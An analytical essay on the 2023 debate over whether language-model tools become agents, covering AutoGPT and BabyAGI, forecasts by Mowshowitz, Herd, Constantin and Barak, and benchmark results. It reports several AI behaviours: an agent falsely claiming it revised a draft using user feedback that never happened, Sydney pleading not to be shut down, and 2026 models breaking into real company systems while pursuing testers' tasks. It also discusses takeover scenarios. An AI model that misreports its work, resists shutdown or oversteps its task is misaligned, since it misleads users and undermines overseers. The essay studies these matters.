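Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, was predicting agents before AutoGPT became known. Researchers at Microsoft had written in a paper on GPT-4 that giving language models agency and motivation of their own was "a fascinating and important direction for future research". At the end of March, in *AI #5*, Mowshowitz called this the worst thing anyone could be working on. "There will be an agent," he wrote. "There will be a goal." He also passed on a point that Alex Lawsen had recently come to accept, that people will build and use AIs to do harm on purpose before anyone has to worry about an AI misreading its instructions. The ChaosGPT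 video appeared about a week later.

In mid-April Mowshowitz made the fuller argument in *On AutoGPT*. The hope he called Plan A was to have AIs that aren't agents. He could imagine people asking a future model how to build safe fusion power plants, and the model just giving its best answer. This is very close to what Karnofsky had wanted from a tool. Mowshowitz wasn't sure the plan was technically feasible, and even if it was, it could work only as long as nobody deliberately wrapped code around the model to make it an agent. He wrote that humanity had now checked whether people would refrain from doing this, and that it "Didn't go great."

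The argument is strong because Plan A requires everyone with access to the model to cooperate. However many people preferred a tool, either Richards or the person behind ChaosGPT could have defeated the plan alone.

The events of April 2023 only partly tested the prediction, because they couldn't show whether coordination to avoid agents would work if somebody tried it. Nobody had seriously tried to talk hobbyists out of building agents, and OpenAI itself had just given ChatGPT plugins. The month showed what people do when nothing discourages them, which fits Kokotajlo's claim that agents are the default and that avoiding them takes coordination.

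As a fallback, Mowshowitz argued that if people are certain to build agents anyway, they should start while the models are weak. This would avoid an agent overhang, in which models could already power strong agents that nobody has yet built.

In the same post he asked what AutoGPT had accomplished and answered "Nothing, absolutely nothing", though he then softened this a little. Some people reported that it was good at market research and faster than using GPT-4 or Bing directly. But the favorable reports seemed limited to jobs that a chat model could do anyway, though AutoGPT perhaps needed less intervention from the user. He was also struck by how few people were showing off results. The lack of results is informative because the same people had been posting excitedly about the program and had good reason to share anything impressive it did.

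Amjad Masad, the head of the programming company Replit, had proposed that the ultimate test of such an agent was whether it could make money. Mowshowitz thought this could serve as an alarm if people said beforehand how much profit an agent would have to make unaided to worry them. It was also a fair test of AutoGPT, because its setup screen suggested a money-making role. Mowshowitz had no example of an agent that had made money.

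### How his predictions turned out

Mowshowitz ended with more than twenty predictions. Most had no date, and he expected to change his mind about many of them by the end of May. These are the ones that bear most directly on whether tools become agents:

- **Agents would be overhyped in the short term.** He expected them to remain severely limited, with neither a string of major accomplishments nor a string of major incidents. That describes the rest of 2023 well.
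- **The first useful agents would be bounded.** They would handle jobs with clear subtasks, use methods already known to work, and often stop to ask a person for help. This was broadly right. In February 2026, Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) reported that agents had begun to reshape software work, but that nobody knew whether they would become reliable enough to win the general public's confidence.
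- **Important economic effects would begin with a model like GPT-4.5, or in about a year.** The year was too short. Axios was still describing early 2026 as the time when a series of projects persuaded enthusiasts that agents could accomplish real tasks.
- **Agents built on the next generation of models would be much more robust, and a lot scarier.** The first half was clearly right. METR reports a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes at a given success rate. For GPT-5, tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*, gave METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. GPT-4's were about five minutes and one minute.
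- **By the end of 2023, somebody would have set agents loose on the internet with no way for humans to control them or shut them down.** There is no known case from that year. An agent that relied on GPT-4 would hardly have qualified, because OpenAI could stop it by closing an account. The prediction needed a capable model that people could run on their own machines, and those that existed in 2023 were much weaker than GPT-4.

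Mowshowitz was most accurate about how well agents would work. He was pessimistic about AutoGPT and optimistic about its successors, and both views turned out to be reasonable. He was least accurate about how soon agents would get out of hand. His failed prediction assumed that an agent would be hard to stop long before it was good at anything else.

### What surprised Seth Herd

Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher with a background in neuroscience, reacted more strongly. Herd's *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023) appeared on LessWrong between 5 April, the date of the ChaosGPT video, and 12 April, when another writer linked to it. An LLM is a large language model, and alignment is the work of making AI pursue what people intend. Herd wrote down ten reasons in a hurry and described the state of mind behind them as "head spinning".

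Herd had long expected people to make language models prompt themselves to imitate human thought. In Herd's view, people think by breaking a problem into parts, working on each, checking their progress and remembering what they have done. A scaffold gives a model rough versions of these abilities. Herd was surprised by how easy this was. By Herd's account, BabyAGI took about three days, and GPT-4 wrote all of the code. Connecting a model to other software was also easier than expected, since GPT-4 could learn to use new tools from a few dozen examples. Herd reasoned that if the first version took so little work, improvements might also be easier than people would have guessed.

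This is the ease claim, and Herd qualified part of it. He called the existing programs "pretty limited and error-prone", and was predicting the near future rather than reporting new abilities. But he also said GPT-4 had made "useful multi-step thinking and planning" easy, which was a claim about the present.

A reader who had spent several days with both programs reported the opposite in the comments on Herd's post. The reader found it surprisingly hard to get useful planning out of them. They went off topic even when writing blog posts from a list or book chapters from an outline, which the reader had expected a language model to do well. The reader had underestimated how much of the work in a chat consisted of constantly giving the model hints, correcting misunderstandings and asking for another attempt.

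The comment identifies a gap in Herd's reasoning. Nakajima's script took over the user's job of asking for the next thing, but the user still had to notice when an answer was off course and discard it. The three days were therefore spent on the easy part and are a poor guide to how long the rest would take.

Another reader, whose position was between the two, thought the programs were "garbage python code" around a model and only sort of worked, but found it frightening that they worked at all. The reader expected OpenAI, Google and DeepMind to pursue the same idea in a much more principled way, and thought it would be obvious within 18 months that people had been wrong to take comfort in GPT models not being agents.

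Herd's one dated forecast was that within a year there would be "an internet full of LLM-bots" thinking up things to do and doing them. Herd didn't give a number, so nobody can score the forecast exactly, but nothing had plainly matched it by April 2024. A later reader quoted the line and wrote, "Did this happen? At least not obviously." Herd eventually agreed that progress had been somewhat slower than expected.

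The description fits 2026 much better. In February of that year, Axios described a "population explosion" of agents online, after the bot share of web traffic grew rapidly during 2025. If that is what Herd meant, the forecast was right about the direction but nearly two years early.

People outside these forums soon began citing AutoGPT as evidence too. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wrote in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* in May 2023 that current language models have little or no agency but that people could turn them into goal-driven systems, "as shown with Auto-GPT". He told David Remnick on The New Yorker Radio Hour that this doesn't require retraining ChatGPT, only giving it the right instructions. He worried about what would happen if somebody did the same with a model smarter than humans, which he thought might arrive in as few as five years.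 He cited AutoGPT only to show that the conversion is possible, so its poor results didn't affect his argument.

### Testing the inference

An observation supports a claim only if it would have been less likely had the claim been false. We can therefore test these readings by supposing that each of the four claims was false in turn and asking how different April 2023 would have looked.

People began building agents almost as soon as developers had access to GPT-4, as expected under the attempt claim. When LessWrong readers discussed the program that Significant Gravitas had put online, one reader listed four attempts to build genuine agents on GPT models, and another added a fifth. Without the attempt claim, we would have expected developers to build better chatbots and programs that summarise documents, and to leave the choice of actions to people.

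Many people were copying each other, so not all such projects count as separate evidence. According to Sequoia Capital, BabyAGI alone inspired a long list of projects. But Nakajima and Richards made quite different designs public within two days of each other. No company had asked either of them to, and neither waited for good results. This strongly supports the attempt claim, at least for models that people don't fear.

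By contrast, much of April 2023 would have looked the same if the ease claim were false. Anyone who can program can write a loop in a few days, whether or not the loop ever finishes a job. Only useful results could have shown whether the claim was true or false, and Mowshowitz had looked for those and found almost none.

Mowshowitz made a far weaker claim than Herd about how easily AI tools could be turned into agents. The writer Sarah Constantin had argued that programs like AutoGPT lacked abilities that real agency requires. Mowshowitz agreed that AutoGPT probably lacked one of them, the ability to keep a goal as its picture of the world changes, and that this might be a fatal weakness. He didn't think somebody with no coding experience could add that ability in a day, but he expected "the whole internet tinkering at this for years" to manage it. Neither a quick start nor a few weeks of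 bad results can settle a forecast that covers years.

The LessWrong commenter who favored Gwern relied on the advantage claim and inferred from the rush to build agents that they have economic value. The rush shows only that people expected agents to be valuable. Evidence that agents were beating tools would have required users to switch from chatting to delegating and stick with it. Mowshowitz didn't expect that soon. He predicted that Microsoft's and Google's assistants, which would keep a human in the loop, would overshadow agents for a good while. Only later would economic pressure lead people to deploy more and more agents and give them more and more authority. Gwern made the same argument about economic pressure, which was still a forecast in April 2023.

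The programs did not test the claim that AI tools have a drive to become agents. Mowshowitz did, however, consider whether a model trained to predict text might begin to act like an agent before anybody turned it into one, perhaps even during training. He wrote, "We don't know," and said he could believe a wide variety of answers.

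## The reply that useful agency is hard to add

AutoGPT's poor results were evidence that useful agency is hard to add. Many people had tried to turn GPT-4 into an agent and had got very little out of it, so perhaps the model lacked something that a scaffold couldn't supply.

Sarah Constantin gave the most detailed account of what that might be. In *Why I am not an AI doomer* (Constantin, 2023), she accepted much of the case made by "doomers", who expect advanced AI to kill everyone or take permanent control. As Mowshowitz summarised it, she agreed that a powerful enough AI with goals would threaten humanity's existence, that people would probably be unable to stop it once it existed, and that such a machine was physically possible. But she didn't believe that anyone was close to building one. She ruled it out for the 2020s and thought it unlikely in the 2030s.

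### What Constantin thought was missing

Constantin thought that language models already had a rough picture of the world, but that a dangerous agent would need a more robust one. It would also need a causal model and goals that persist when the agent changes how it represents the world, and she thought nobody was close to building either.

A causal model matters because, as Constantin put it, agency "requires reasoning about the consequences of one's actions". An agent has to know what its actions would cause, which can differ from what usually happens alongside them. A reader of the essay gave the example of wind and swaying trees. Someone who could only watch would see that the two occur together, but not which causes the other. Shaking a tree on a still day would show that the swaying doesn't cause the wind. A model that learns only from text can't run such experiments as it learns.

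Her other requirement concerns ontology, the set of categories someone uses to describe the world. Constantin's example was a chess engine trained on one format for recording the game, which generally couldn't transfer its knowledge to another. In an agent, the same weakness would affect its goals. Suppose a program's job is to keep a company's customers happy, and it tracks them as rows in a spreadsheet. The company then moves its records to a new system organised by household. A human employee would carry on with the same job, but a program whose goal depended on the spreadsheet might keep improving the old numbers even though they no longer described the customers.

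Constantin also described how the difference feels to the person experiencing it. In a passage that The Deep Dish's *AI doom* quotes at length, someone trying to fix a device works "on autopilot", trying the usual tricks without success, then has a "moment of clarity", looks at the device differently and sees which part has to come off first. She considered this switch a change in kind.

The Weather-Master run fits her description well. The model kept tidying the same subtraction and resubmitting it, even after the user stepped in. A moment of clarity would have meant noticing that the review command never ran the code.

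One of Constantin's readers objected that AI systems could learn about cause and effect from video games, where they can easily try things and see what happens. Another doubted that people are born with much of this ability, and cited a baseball player who wore two different socks because he had once done so by accident and played better. A third pointed out that engineers can easily connect a chess engine to a vision system and have it play from pictures of the board.

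Somebody answered that this last setup contains two AI systems joined by code, and that the chess engine alone still can't read a picture. That is true, but it matters only if the engine has to do everything alone. Another reader compared such models to pieces of a brain, none of which pursues a goal by itself. If an assembled system can do what its parts can't, then GPT-4 with a scaffold may have abilities that GPT-4 alone lacks. AutoGPT's failure shows that its particular scaffold didn't make up for what GPT-4 lacked, but a better one might have.

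Constantin's defenders had a better point in reply to a reader who argued that agency would appear as soon as a prompt called for it. One of them wrote that a task requiring agency doesn't create the ability, and that an AI without the ability will do the task badly. For example, AutoGPT's prompt included an instruction to self-criticize, but Weather-Master never produced any self-criticism.

### Whether tinkering and money would supply it

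Mowshowitz admired the essay but disagreed with most of it. He expected years of tinkering to give AI models goals at least as robust as those of humans. He didn't expect causality to need separate work, because he couldn't see how anything could have a working model of the world that left out what causes what. He therefore expected the models' causal understanding to improve with their general understanding.

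Constantin had argued that researchers succeed professionally through rapid, incremental improvements to neural networks, so the dangerous advance would have to come from "rare maverick dreamer types" willing to spend years on an idea without reward. There might be few enough of them, on this view, for somebody to talk to each one and persuade them not to work too hard at it. Mowshowitz could imagine the problems being much harder than he expected, but he was surest that solving them would be profitable. He called agents the next "big commercial white whale" and wrote that if the missing abilities were never found, it would be because they were hard to find, not because nobody had looked.

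He had the stronger argument on this point even in April 2023. Nakajima and Richards both started from the idea of an automatic entrepreneur, and neither was working in obscurity or toward a distant goal.

Mowshowitz also took up Constantin's distinction between autopilot and clear thought, arguing that people spend most of their working hours on autopilot and still do a great deal of valuable work. An agent that could only follow established routines would never surprise anyone and so wouldn't be very dangerous, but it could be worth a lot of money. Someone could therefore accept Constantin's account of what an agent needs to be dangerous and still expect useful agents soon.

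This also makes her essay hard to judge. The strongest models of late 2026 often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and jobs that long require recovering from steps that went wrong. Either the models now have a working version of the abilities on Constantin's list, or useful work needs less of them than the failures of 2023 suggested. Neither possibility refutes her forecast, which was about dangerous agents and covers several more years. Some of the weakness she described may persist outside well-defined tasks. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (recorded July 2026) lists the gap between clean and messy work among the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting.

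### Two meanings of "agency"

After AutoGPT's first public failures, a LessWrong post objected to calling artificial general intelligence "just a technology". The post argued that technologies do what their designers intended, apart from accidents and side effects, whereas a full agent chooses its own subgoals, which might include stopping people from interfering with it. It cited Gwern and called it implausible that humanity would stop short of building such agents.

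The first commenter had followed the argument that AI tools become agents since Karnofsky raised the subject, and had almost believed it. But language models showed a "very surprising lack of agency", and as far as the commenter could tell, no AI safety theorist had predicted that systems could seem so intelligent yet act so little like agents. The commenter would trust the theorists' warnings more if their theories had made good predictions.

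Another reader disagreed and wrote that the models show an "enormous amount of agency". The reader argued that they write plans nobody asked for, as expected of systems trained to imitate text by human agents, and that engineers had put them in control of robots without further training. The reader also recalled that in June 2020 it had taken only a few weeks for somebody to connect GPT-3 to a command line and try to make it run by itself. Google's LaMDA soon got access to the live internet, startups such as Adept set out to turn language models into agents, and OpenAI added plugins. The reader wrote that competition kept increasing the models' agency, "exactly as predicted", because more agency made them more useful.

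The first commenter then suggested a reason for the disagreement: "Maybe we understand agency differently." The commenter said a model will use a tool if someone gives it one, but saw no drive in it to change the world to its liking. Language models, the commenter wrote, "react to stimuli, then go silent again", and they weren't trying to escape from their box and didn't care about the box or anything else.

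One of them used "agency" to mean a drive of the model's own, and the other used it to mean the ability to act usefully. Most of what people had seen by then was evidence about only one of these.

| What people had seen | Does the model have a drive of its own? | Is it useful in acting? |
|---|---|---|
| A chat model does nothing between messages | Evidence against | No evidence |
| Sydney pleaded with users not to shut it down | Weak evidence for | No evidence |
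| Models named suitable functions when a scaffold offered them | No evidence | Evidence for |
| AutoGPT kept sending finished code for review | No evidence | Evidence against |
| Somebody tried to automate GPT-3 within weeks | No evidence | Evidence that people expected it to be |

Both commenters were largely right, since the models had shown little sign of a drive and people were connecting them to everything they could. The example from 2020 is the most valuable part of the exchange because it considerably strengthens the claim that people will try to turn tools into agents. It shows people trying this with a language model almost three years before AutoGPT, when the models were much weaker and such attempts weren't yet popular. It doesn't support the claim that the conversion is easy, since the reader reported an attempt but no success.

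The complaint about failed predictions is fair to only some theorists. Karnofsky and Drexler had both described highly capable AI without a drive, and Bostrom's prediction was too indefinite for GPT-4's passivity to contradict it. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* treats that compatibility as a strength. It accepts that nothing inside language models is quietly plotting to gain power, but concludes that the models are not yet on the way to full general intelligence and that the theory still stands for systems that reach it.

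That is logically sound. But if GPT-4's lack of a drive doesn't count against the theory because GPT-4 isn't the right kind of system, then defenders of the theory can't cite Sydney's pleas as evidence for it either. They also need to say in advance which systems would count.

One LessWrong reader counted anything that behaves like an error-correcting code as an agent, including two thermostats working against each other to control a room's temperature. The Deep Dish set a stricter condition, arguing in a 2025 essay that an agent must have something at stake. It said an amoeba qualifies because it is always working to keep itself from falling apart, while a language model loses nothing when it makes a mistake and so can't want anything. The essay allows that developers may still get "decent quasi-agents" out of such models, because good mimicry is enough for many purposes. But its definition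 can exclude a program that does a week of somebody's work, so it can't help anyone predict which programs will be useful or harmful.

The two meanings of "agent" may also converge at high levels of ability. To reach a distant target in a world full of surprises, a system has to notice each obstacle and find a way past it. A system that does this reliably behaves as though it wants the target, whatever is happening inside it. GPT-4 in a loop stopped early, drifted off task or repeated itself, so its lack of apparent desire and its poor performance on long tasks may have been the same problem. If so, making agents more useful would also make them more persistent, including where persistence is unwelcome. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, some models broke into real companies' systems while pursuing testers' tasks, which suggests that an agent can pursue somebody else's goal recklessly without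 developing one of its own.

The post's author agreed with the first commenter that language models were "marvelously non-agentic", but didn't expect this to last. AutoGPT was a quick first try that had failed in public, and the author expected more serious attempts. The author also argued that a goal written in plain English could function as a drive in practice. The author was more cautious than Gwern about the advantage claim, and thought the value of agency could turn out to be anywhere from huge to so small that people would hardly use it.

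### Barak's forklift

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, described a future in which AI remains a tool. He called GPT an "intelligence forklift", a machine that does difficult mental work for whoever operates it.

Developers build a system like ChatGPT in two stages. In pretraining, they train a network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous fixed collection of writing. They then adapt it with examples of good answers, reinforcement learning from people's ratings, and carefully written prompts. Barak put pretraining's share of the computation at 99.9%. In his example of a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4, almost all the computation would have gone into a predictor that has no goals and takes no actions, and a thin "adapter" would turn it into a trader. A chatbot has an adapter too. If all the computing behind such an agent cost $100 million, the adapter would account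 for about $100,000 on these proportions.

Barak expected this division to last because acting is a slow way to learn. He asked readers to imagine training a model for 3.6 trillion steps, with the model taking an action and waiting for a reward at each one. If each action took one second and the model took them one after another, training would last about 114,000 years. Predicting text involves no waiting, because the next word is already in the training text. So if intelligence grows with computation, as Barak assumed, most intelligence will come from prediction.

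Gwern had argued that a system learns more from each example if it chooses its own. Barak argued that passive examples are so much easier to obtain that a developer can use vastly more of them. The two positions are compatible. Barak's arithmetic also depends on how quickly results come back and how many copies can practise at once. A million copies taking one action per second would need only about 42 days. A model learning to run a restaurant couldn't get results that quickly, but software can check programs and mathematical proofs at about that speed.

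Barak granted that people would build agents, that agents would be useful, and that restricting the world to tools would sacrifice some of the economic benefit. He was not arguing that useful agency is hard to add. He expected tools and agents to specialise, while Gwern expected them to compete.

The forklift picture is consistent with easy conversion because the expensive part is finished before the conversion starts. A hobbyist who uses GPT-4 through the API pays towards its training only through the price of each call, and can write an adapter in a weekend. That has remained true. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls a simple agent loop the new "hello world" of AI engineering, after the text that a beginner's first program traditionally displays.

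Barak's view is also consistent with a future in which AI tools remain in use. The predictor underneath an agent is still a predictor, and a company that has paid for one can sell it as a chatbot, a translator and an agent at the same time. Because turning a predictor into an agent takes little work, people can do it whenever they want an agent, but they may not always want one. Barak would have predicted both a rush to build agents and hundreds of millions of contented chatbot users.

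One reader summarised the position as saying that tools don't necessarily become agents. Another replied that the world could certainly be in that state, "temporarily". Kokotajlo, who had told West that development was on course for agents, thought much of Barak's account was already common ground but doubted the conclusions people might draw from it. In his view, intelligence and agency are different but tend to arrive together, because training a network to accomplish many difficult tasks produces both. Training it only to predict text produces mostly intelligence, but the result is very easy to turn into an agent, and competition pushes people to do so. He gave AutoGPT as his example.

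AutoGPT is a slightly awkward example for both of them. If GPT-4 already had the intelligence and lacked only a light adapter, the poor performance of so many adapters needs explaining. An adapter can use a small share of the computation and still be difficult to get right. AutoGPT's adapter also consisted entirely of prompts and code, while Barak's list included further training, which the hobbyists couldn't do on GPT-4. Their failure could therefore mean that a light adapter was possible but nobody had yet worked out how to make it, or that GPT-4 wasn't yet capable enough.

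### How much the failure should have counted

People holding any of several incompatible views would thus have expected bad results in April 2023. A short calculation, with probabilities that are only illustrative, shows how little such evidence helps decide between those views.

Take two views that start at even odds. One holds that wrapping a model in a scaffold will work once models improve. Somebody who believes this should still expect the earliest attempts to fail, say with probability 0.8. The other view holds that wrapping can't supply what is missing, and it predicts early failure with probability 0.95. To update on the failure, multiply each starting probability by the probability of failure under that view, then compare the results:

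- Wrapping works once models improve: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4
- Wrapping can't supply what is missing: 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475
- Updated probability of the second view: 0.475 / (0.4 + 0.475) = about 54%

A sceptic would have been right to move from 50% to 54% confidence on the evidence from AutoGPT, but not to announce that it had settled the matter.

The many failed projects added little support for the sceptical view, because most of them copied one another and called the same few OpenAI models. Their failures were closer to one result that many people obtained. Even if each failure were independent evidence of this strength, it would take thirteen to raise the probability of the sceptical view to 90%.

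The numbers are very different for anyone who had expected a short program around GPT-4 to be enough. Suppose that early failure had a probability of only 0.1 under this view, and that all three views were equally likely at the start.

| View | Before | Probability of early failure | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short program around GPT-4 is enough | 33% | 0.1 | 5% |
| Wrapping works once models improve | 33% | 0.8 | 43% |
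| Wrapping can't supply what is missing | 33% | 0.95 | 51% |

The failure nearly rules out the strongest form of the claim that agency is easy to add, but it gives little reason to choose between the other two. This is probably why the two sides drew different lessons from it. People who had heard that AutoGPT would run their business saw that prediction fail, while Mowshowitz, who had predicted that the programs would stay severely limited in the short term, had little reason to change his mind.

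The result depends most on the 0.8. A reader who thinks believers in wrapping expected success, and so gives early failure only an even chance under their view, should move to about 66% confidence in the sceptics' view. People can easily lower their stated expectations after a disappointment, so forecasts they wrote down beforehand deserve more weight here than later explanations of why the failure was unsurprising.

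An early success would have been far more informative. With the original figures, it had a probability of 0.05 under the sceptical view and 0.2 under the other, so it would have lowered the probability of the sceptical view from 50% to 20%.

People would also have learned more from a second attempt with a much stronger model. Suppose such an attempt has a 0.8 chance of working if the optimistic view is right and a 0.1 chance if the sceptical view is right. Another failure would raise the probability of the sceptical view from 54% to about 84%, and a success would lower it to about 13%. The hobbyists couldn't run that experiment in April 2023, because GPT-4 was the strongest model they could get.

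## How well the 2023 agents performed when tested

In spring 2023, a reviewer for the technology site Tom's Hardware tried AutoGPT and BabyAGI for a couple of weeks and couldn't find one practical job that either did well. In the best session, an AutoGPT agent worked on a three-page website for Geek-in-Chief Designs, a web design company the reviewer had invented. The goals included a privacy policy stating that the company doesn't collect or sell user data.

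After about 45 minutes and dozens of steps, the agent had given the reviewer three web pages, so in a sense it had finished. But the home page described a nonexistent team of experienced developers, and the privacy policy stated that the company might collect visitors' names, addresses and browsing behavior.

In another session, AutoGPT wrote a tutorial on the Windows 11 Start menu that confused the menu with Start11, a separate program. The model then proposed testing the draft on a group of users. The reviewer, curious how it would find any, approved the step. About ten seconds later, the model wrote that it had refined the tutorial based on the feedback, though the text had barely changed and no users had tested it.

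BabyAGI's job was to choose five Windows topics and write a guide to each. It made a list and wrote the first guide, but then replaced the whole list and started again. It never got to the second item, and it sometimes returned to a topic from two steps earlier.

The log that Corin published on 23 April begins with an agent assigned to manage an investment portfolio. It ran two sensible searches, then repeatedly tried to download the same Forbes article, even after Corin narrowed the request to mutual funds. Corin restarted it with the same goals, and the model chose the command for doing nothing. When Corin asked only for some stocks worth buying, the model repeated its plan almost word for word and again did nothing.

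Corin then asked for a dinner-party menu and a shopping list. AutoGPT found an article about recipes but got stuck on a question it had generated about which appetizers were easy and could be made in advance. Finally, Corin asked it to find one simple, healthy recipe and save it to a file. After visiting the same website several times, the model recommended a Tuscan vegetable soup, with a link that didn't work. Corin decided to keep using language models as a tool.

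These are only a few people's experiences, but the successes others advertised were also modest. The New Atlas reviewer noted that a website someone proudly showed on Twitter would turn out to be a contact form on a colored background.

That reviewer also roughly compared AutoGPT with ChatGPT. AutoGPT's song-finding agent saved lyrics and chords for five campfire songs, then started over and wasted ten or more steps. Given the same goals and a web-search extension, ChatGPT almost immediately returned a list of songs with links to song sheets. The reviewer fairly presented this as evidence that AutoGPT was wasteful, but none of ChatGPT's links worked, while AutoGPT had saved lyrics and chords that people could use.

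### Where the failures came from

The do-nothing run shows how a loop can form. Doing nothing produces no new information, so the next prompt is almost the same as the last one, but with an added example of the model doing nothing. A model trained to continue text will tend to continue that pattern. A few lines of code could have detected the repetition, but they would only have ended the run sooner unless the model could produce a different action.

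The recipe searches got stuck for a different reason. To get information from a web page, AutoGPT's main model wrote a question, and the scaffold returned an answer drawn from the page's text instead of the text itself. In Corin's last run, the question was "Find a simple and healthy recipe", and the answer was that the text gave no information on finding one. That may have been literally true, even of a page full of recipes. The question was poor, but the scaffold was also at fault for returning so little of the page.

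Distraction had different causes in the two programs. BabyAGI produced endless guides because its design included no rule for stopping. AutoGPT's song-finding agent started over because the model didn't mark the job complete, though AutoGPT's standing instruction to review its work continuously probably contributed.

The memory loss was mostly due to the scaffold. BabyAGI's lookup returned only the names of finished tasks, so the model received little information about what earlier guides contained. AutoGPT stored more, but Han Xiao of the AI company Jina complained that it couldn't reuse research from one run when repeating the same job.

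Both programs also divided jobs into tasks that they couldn't carry out. BabyAGI's default objective was to solve world hunger, and its first list included setting up food banks and working with governments. The model wrote these tasks, but BabyAGI's planning prompts contained no list of what the program could do. AutoGPT's prompt contained such a list, but the model still planned to survey users and upload files to a web server, so more of the problem there was due to the model.

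The model also invented facts in ordinary chat, but the agent loop made them more harmful because it put each one into the next prompt as though it were true. Once the model had falsely written that it had collected feedback, later steps could build on that claim.

The Tom's Hardware reviewer pointed out that a human designer would have asked for more details about the company. AutoGPT couldn't ask because its prompt banned user assistance. Users could correct an agent partway through, at the approval prompt, though the reviewer complained that they couldn't. Corin and the user of Weather-Master both tried this, but their runs still failed.

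### One loop with four models

Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, ran the first systematic tests of AutoGPT. They kept its loop and changed the model inside it, trying GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Vicuna (a much weaker model) and Anthropic's Claude.

One test used WebShop, a simulated store with more than a million products copied from Amazon. The agent received a request for a product, such as a folding faux-leather storage box of a certain size for under $160. It succeeded only if it bought a product that matched the request on every point, including options and price. The other test, ALFWorld, consists of household games played in text. The agent might have to work out how to heat a mug and then put it on the countertop.

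For comparison, the researchers used small models that other teams had trained on demonstrations of these particular tasks.

| System | WebShop (50 requests) | ALFWorld (134 games) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 14% | 8.2% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| AutoGPT with Vicuna | 0% | 0% |
| Model trained for the task | 22.7% | 30.6% |

GPT-4's ALFWorld result is impressive because it won far more games than the trained model, despite having no special training for them and being allowed fewer steps (35 instead of 50). In WebShop the two were practically tied, with a gap of less than one request in 50. AutoGPT with GPT-4 bought something in 68% of WebShop runs, and about two thirds of those purchases were wrong.

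Yang and colleagues concluded that AutoGPT showed potential for practical use. That seems too generous, since it usually bought the wrong item when tested as a shopping assistant. The researchers had also made its tasks easier than those a home user would give it. Each environment allowed only a few kinds of action, and they included one to three worked examples of how to use them because AutoGPT performed poorly without examples. *AutoGen* (2023), which introduced a competing framework for building agents, reports difficulty getting AutoGPT to follow the instructions for another set of web exercises.

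Yang and colleagues found that the choice of model made a very large difference. They did not test people, and they did not test GPT-4 without the loop, so their results do not show how much the loop added.

### Ordinary jobs on the web

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on more realistic jobs, using working copies of four kinds of website: a shop, a discussion forum, a site for sharing code, and the back office of an online store. It also provides a map, a calculator and an offline Wikipedia. The 812 tasks include finding out when a customer last bought shampoo and deleting a scammer's reviews. One of the harder tasks is to find Pittsburgh's art museums, plan an efficient route between them and add it to a document. A program checks whether the agent got the right answer or made the right change, so an agent can't pass just by reporting success.

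The best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science students tried one task from each of 170 groups of similar tasks and completed 78.24% of them, taking an average of 110 seconds per task. About half of the students' failures came from misreading the request or leaving part of it undone.

The researchers wrote the agent themselves as a simple loop, and its mistakes resembled AutoGPT's. In one run it typed "DMV area" into a search box that already contained those words, then kept typing them until it ran out of steps. Asked to name the best-selling product of 2022, it answered from a list of recent bestsellers on the home page instead of generating the sales report.

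Its score also depended heavily on one sentence in the prompt, which told the model how to answer if it believed a task was impossible. The test included some impossible tasks, such as finding a phone number that the shop didn't list. When the prompt included the sentence, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks. Removing it raised the success rate on possible tasks from 8.63% to 13.02%, but reduced the share of impossible tasks that the agent recognised from 78% to 44%.

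Deleting one sentence from the prompt improved the agent's performance by half, which suggests that other people's agents in 2023 could also have done much better with different prompts. Even so, the improved agent still did far worse than the students.

### GPT-4 with and without AutoGPT

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) made it possible to compare agents with plain chat models, which can't attempt WebArena's tasks because they can't click on anything. Its 466 questions have short answers, and either kind of system could attempt them. One question asks how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne patients, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. A person can find the answer, 90, in about eight minutes.

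The questions come in three levels. Level 1 questions generally take no more than five steps and at most one tool, such as a web browser. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools. The researchers came from Meta, the AI company Hugging Face and AutoGPT, so the team had no obvious reason to make AutoGPT look bad.

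The tests covered GPT-4 on its own, the newer GPT-4 Turbo, and AutoGPT running on GPT-4. They also covered GPT-4 in ChatGPT with plugins for browsing, calculating or reading files, which a researcher picked for each question. The overall percentages for the AI systems below are calculated from their scores at each level.

| System | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | Overall |
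|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 7.0% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 14.6% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 92% |

This is the most direct test from 2023 of the claim that AI tools easily become agents, and AutoGPT did badly. GPT-4 alone, without web access, answered about 20 questions correctly, sometimes because it had memorised the necessary facts. AutoGPT gave the same model a web browser, files and no limit on steps, and answered 22 correctly. On Level 1 questions, AutoGPT took 7.6 minutes on average, compared with 11 seconds for GPT-4 alone and 6.8 minutes for a person.

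AutoGPT answered about eight more Level 1 questions than GPT-4 did, but about five fewer at Level 2, where it got only one right. Mialon and colleagues wrote that AutoGPT was disappointing even at Level 1 compared with GPT-4 alone, but it scored higher there in their own results. They averaged three runs of GPT-4 and apparently had only one of AutoGPT, so chance could explain much of either gap. The loop may have helped with short searches but gone off track in longer ones.

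GPT-4 answered about 68 questions with plugins, which rules out the explanation that it couldn't use tools at all. It could also revise a search that hadn't worked. When asked about the color of an object at the end of the film *Goldfinger*, it first searched for the object, learned that it was a parachute, and then searched for the parachute's color.

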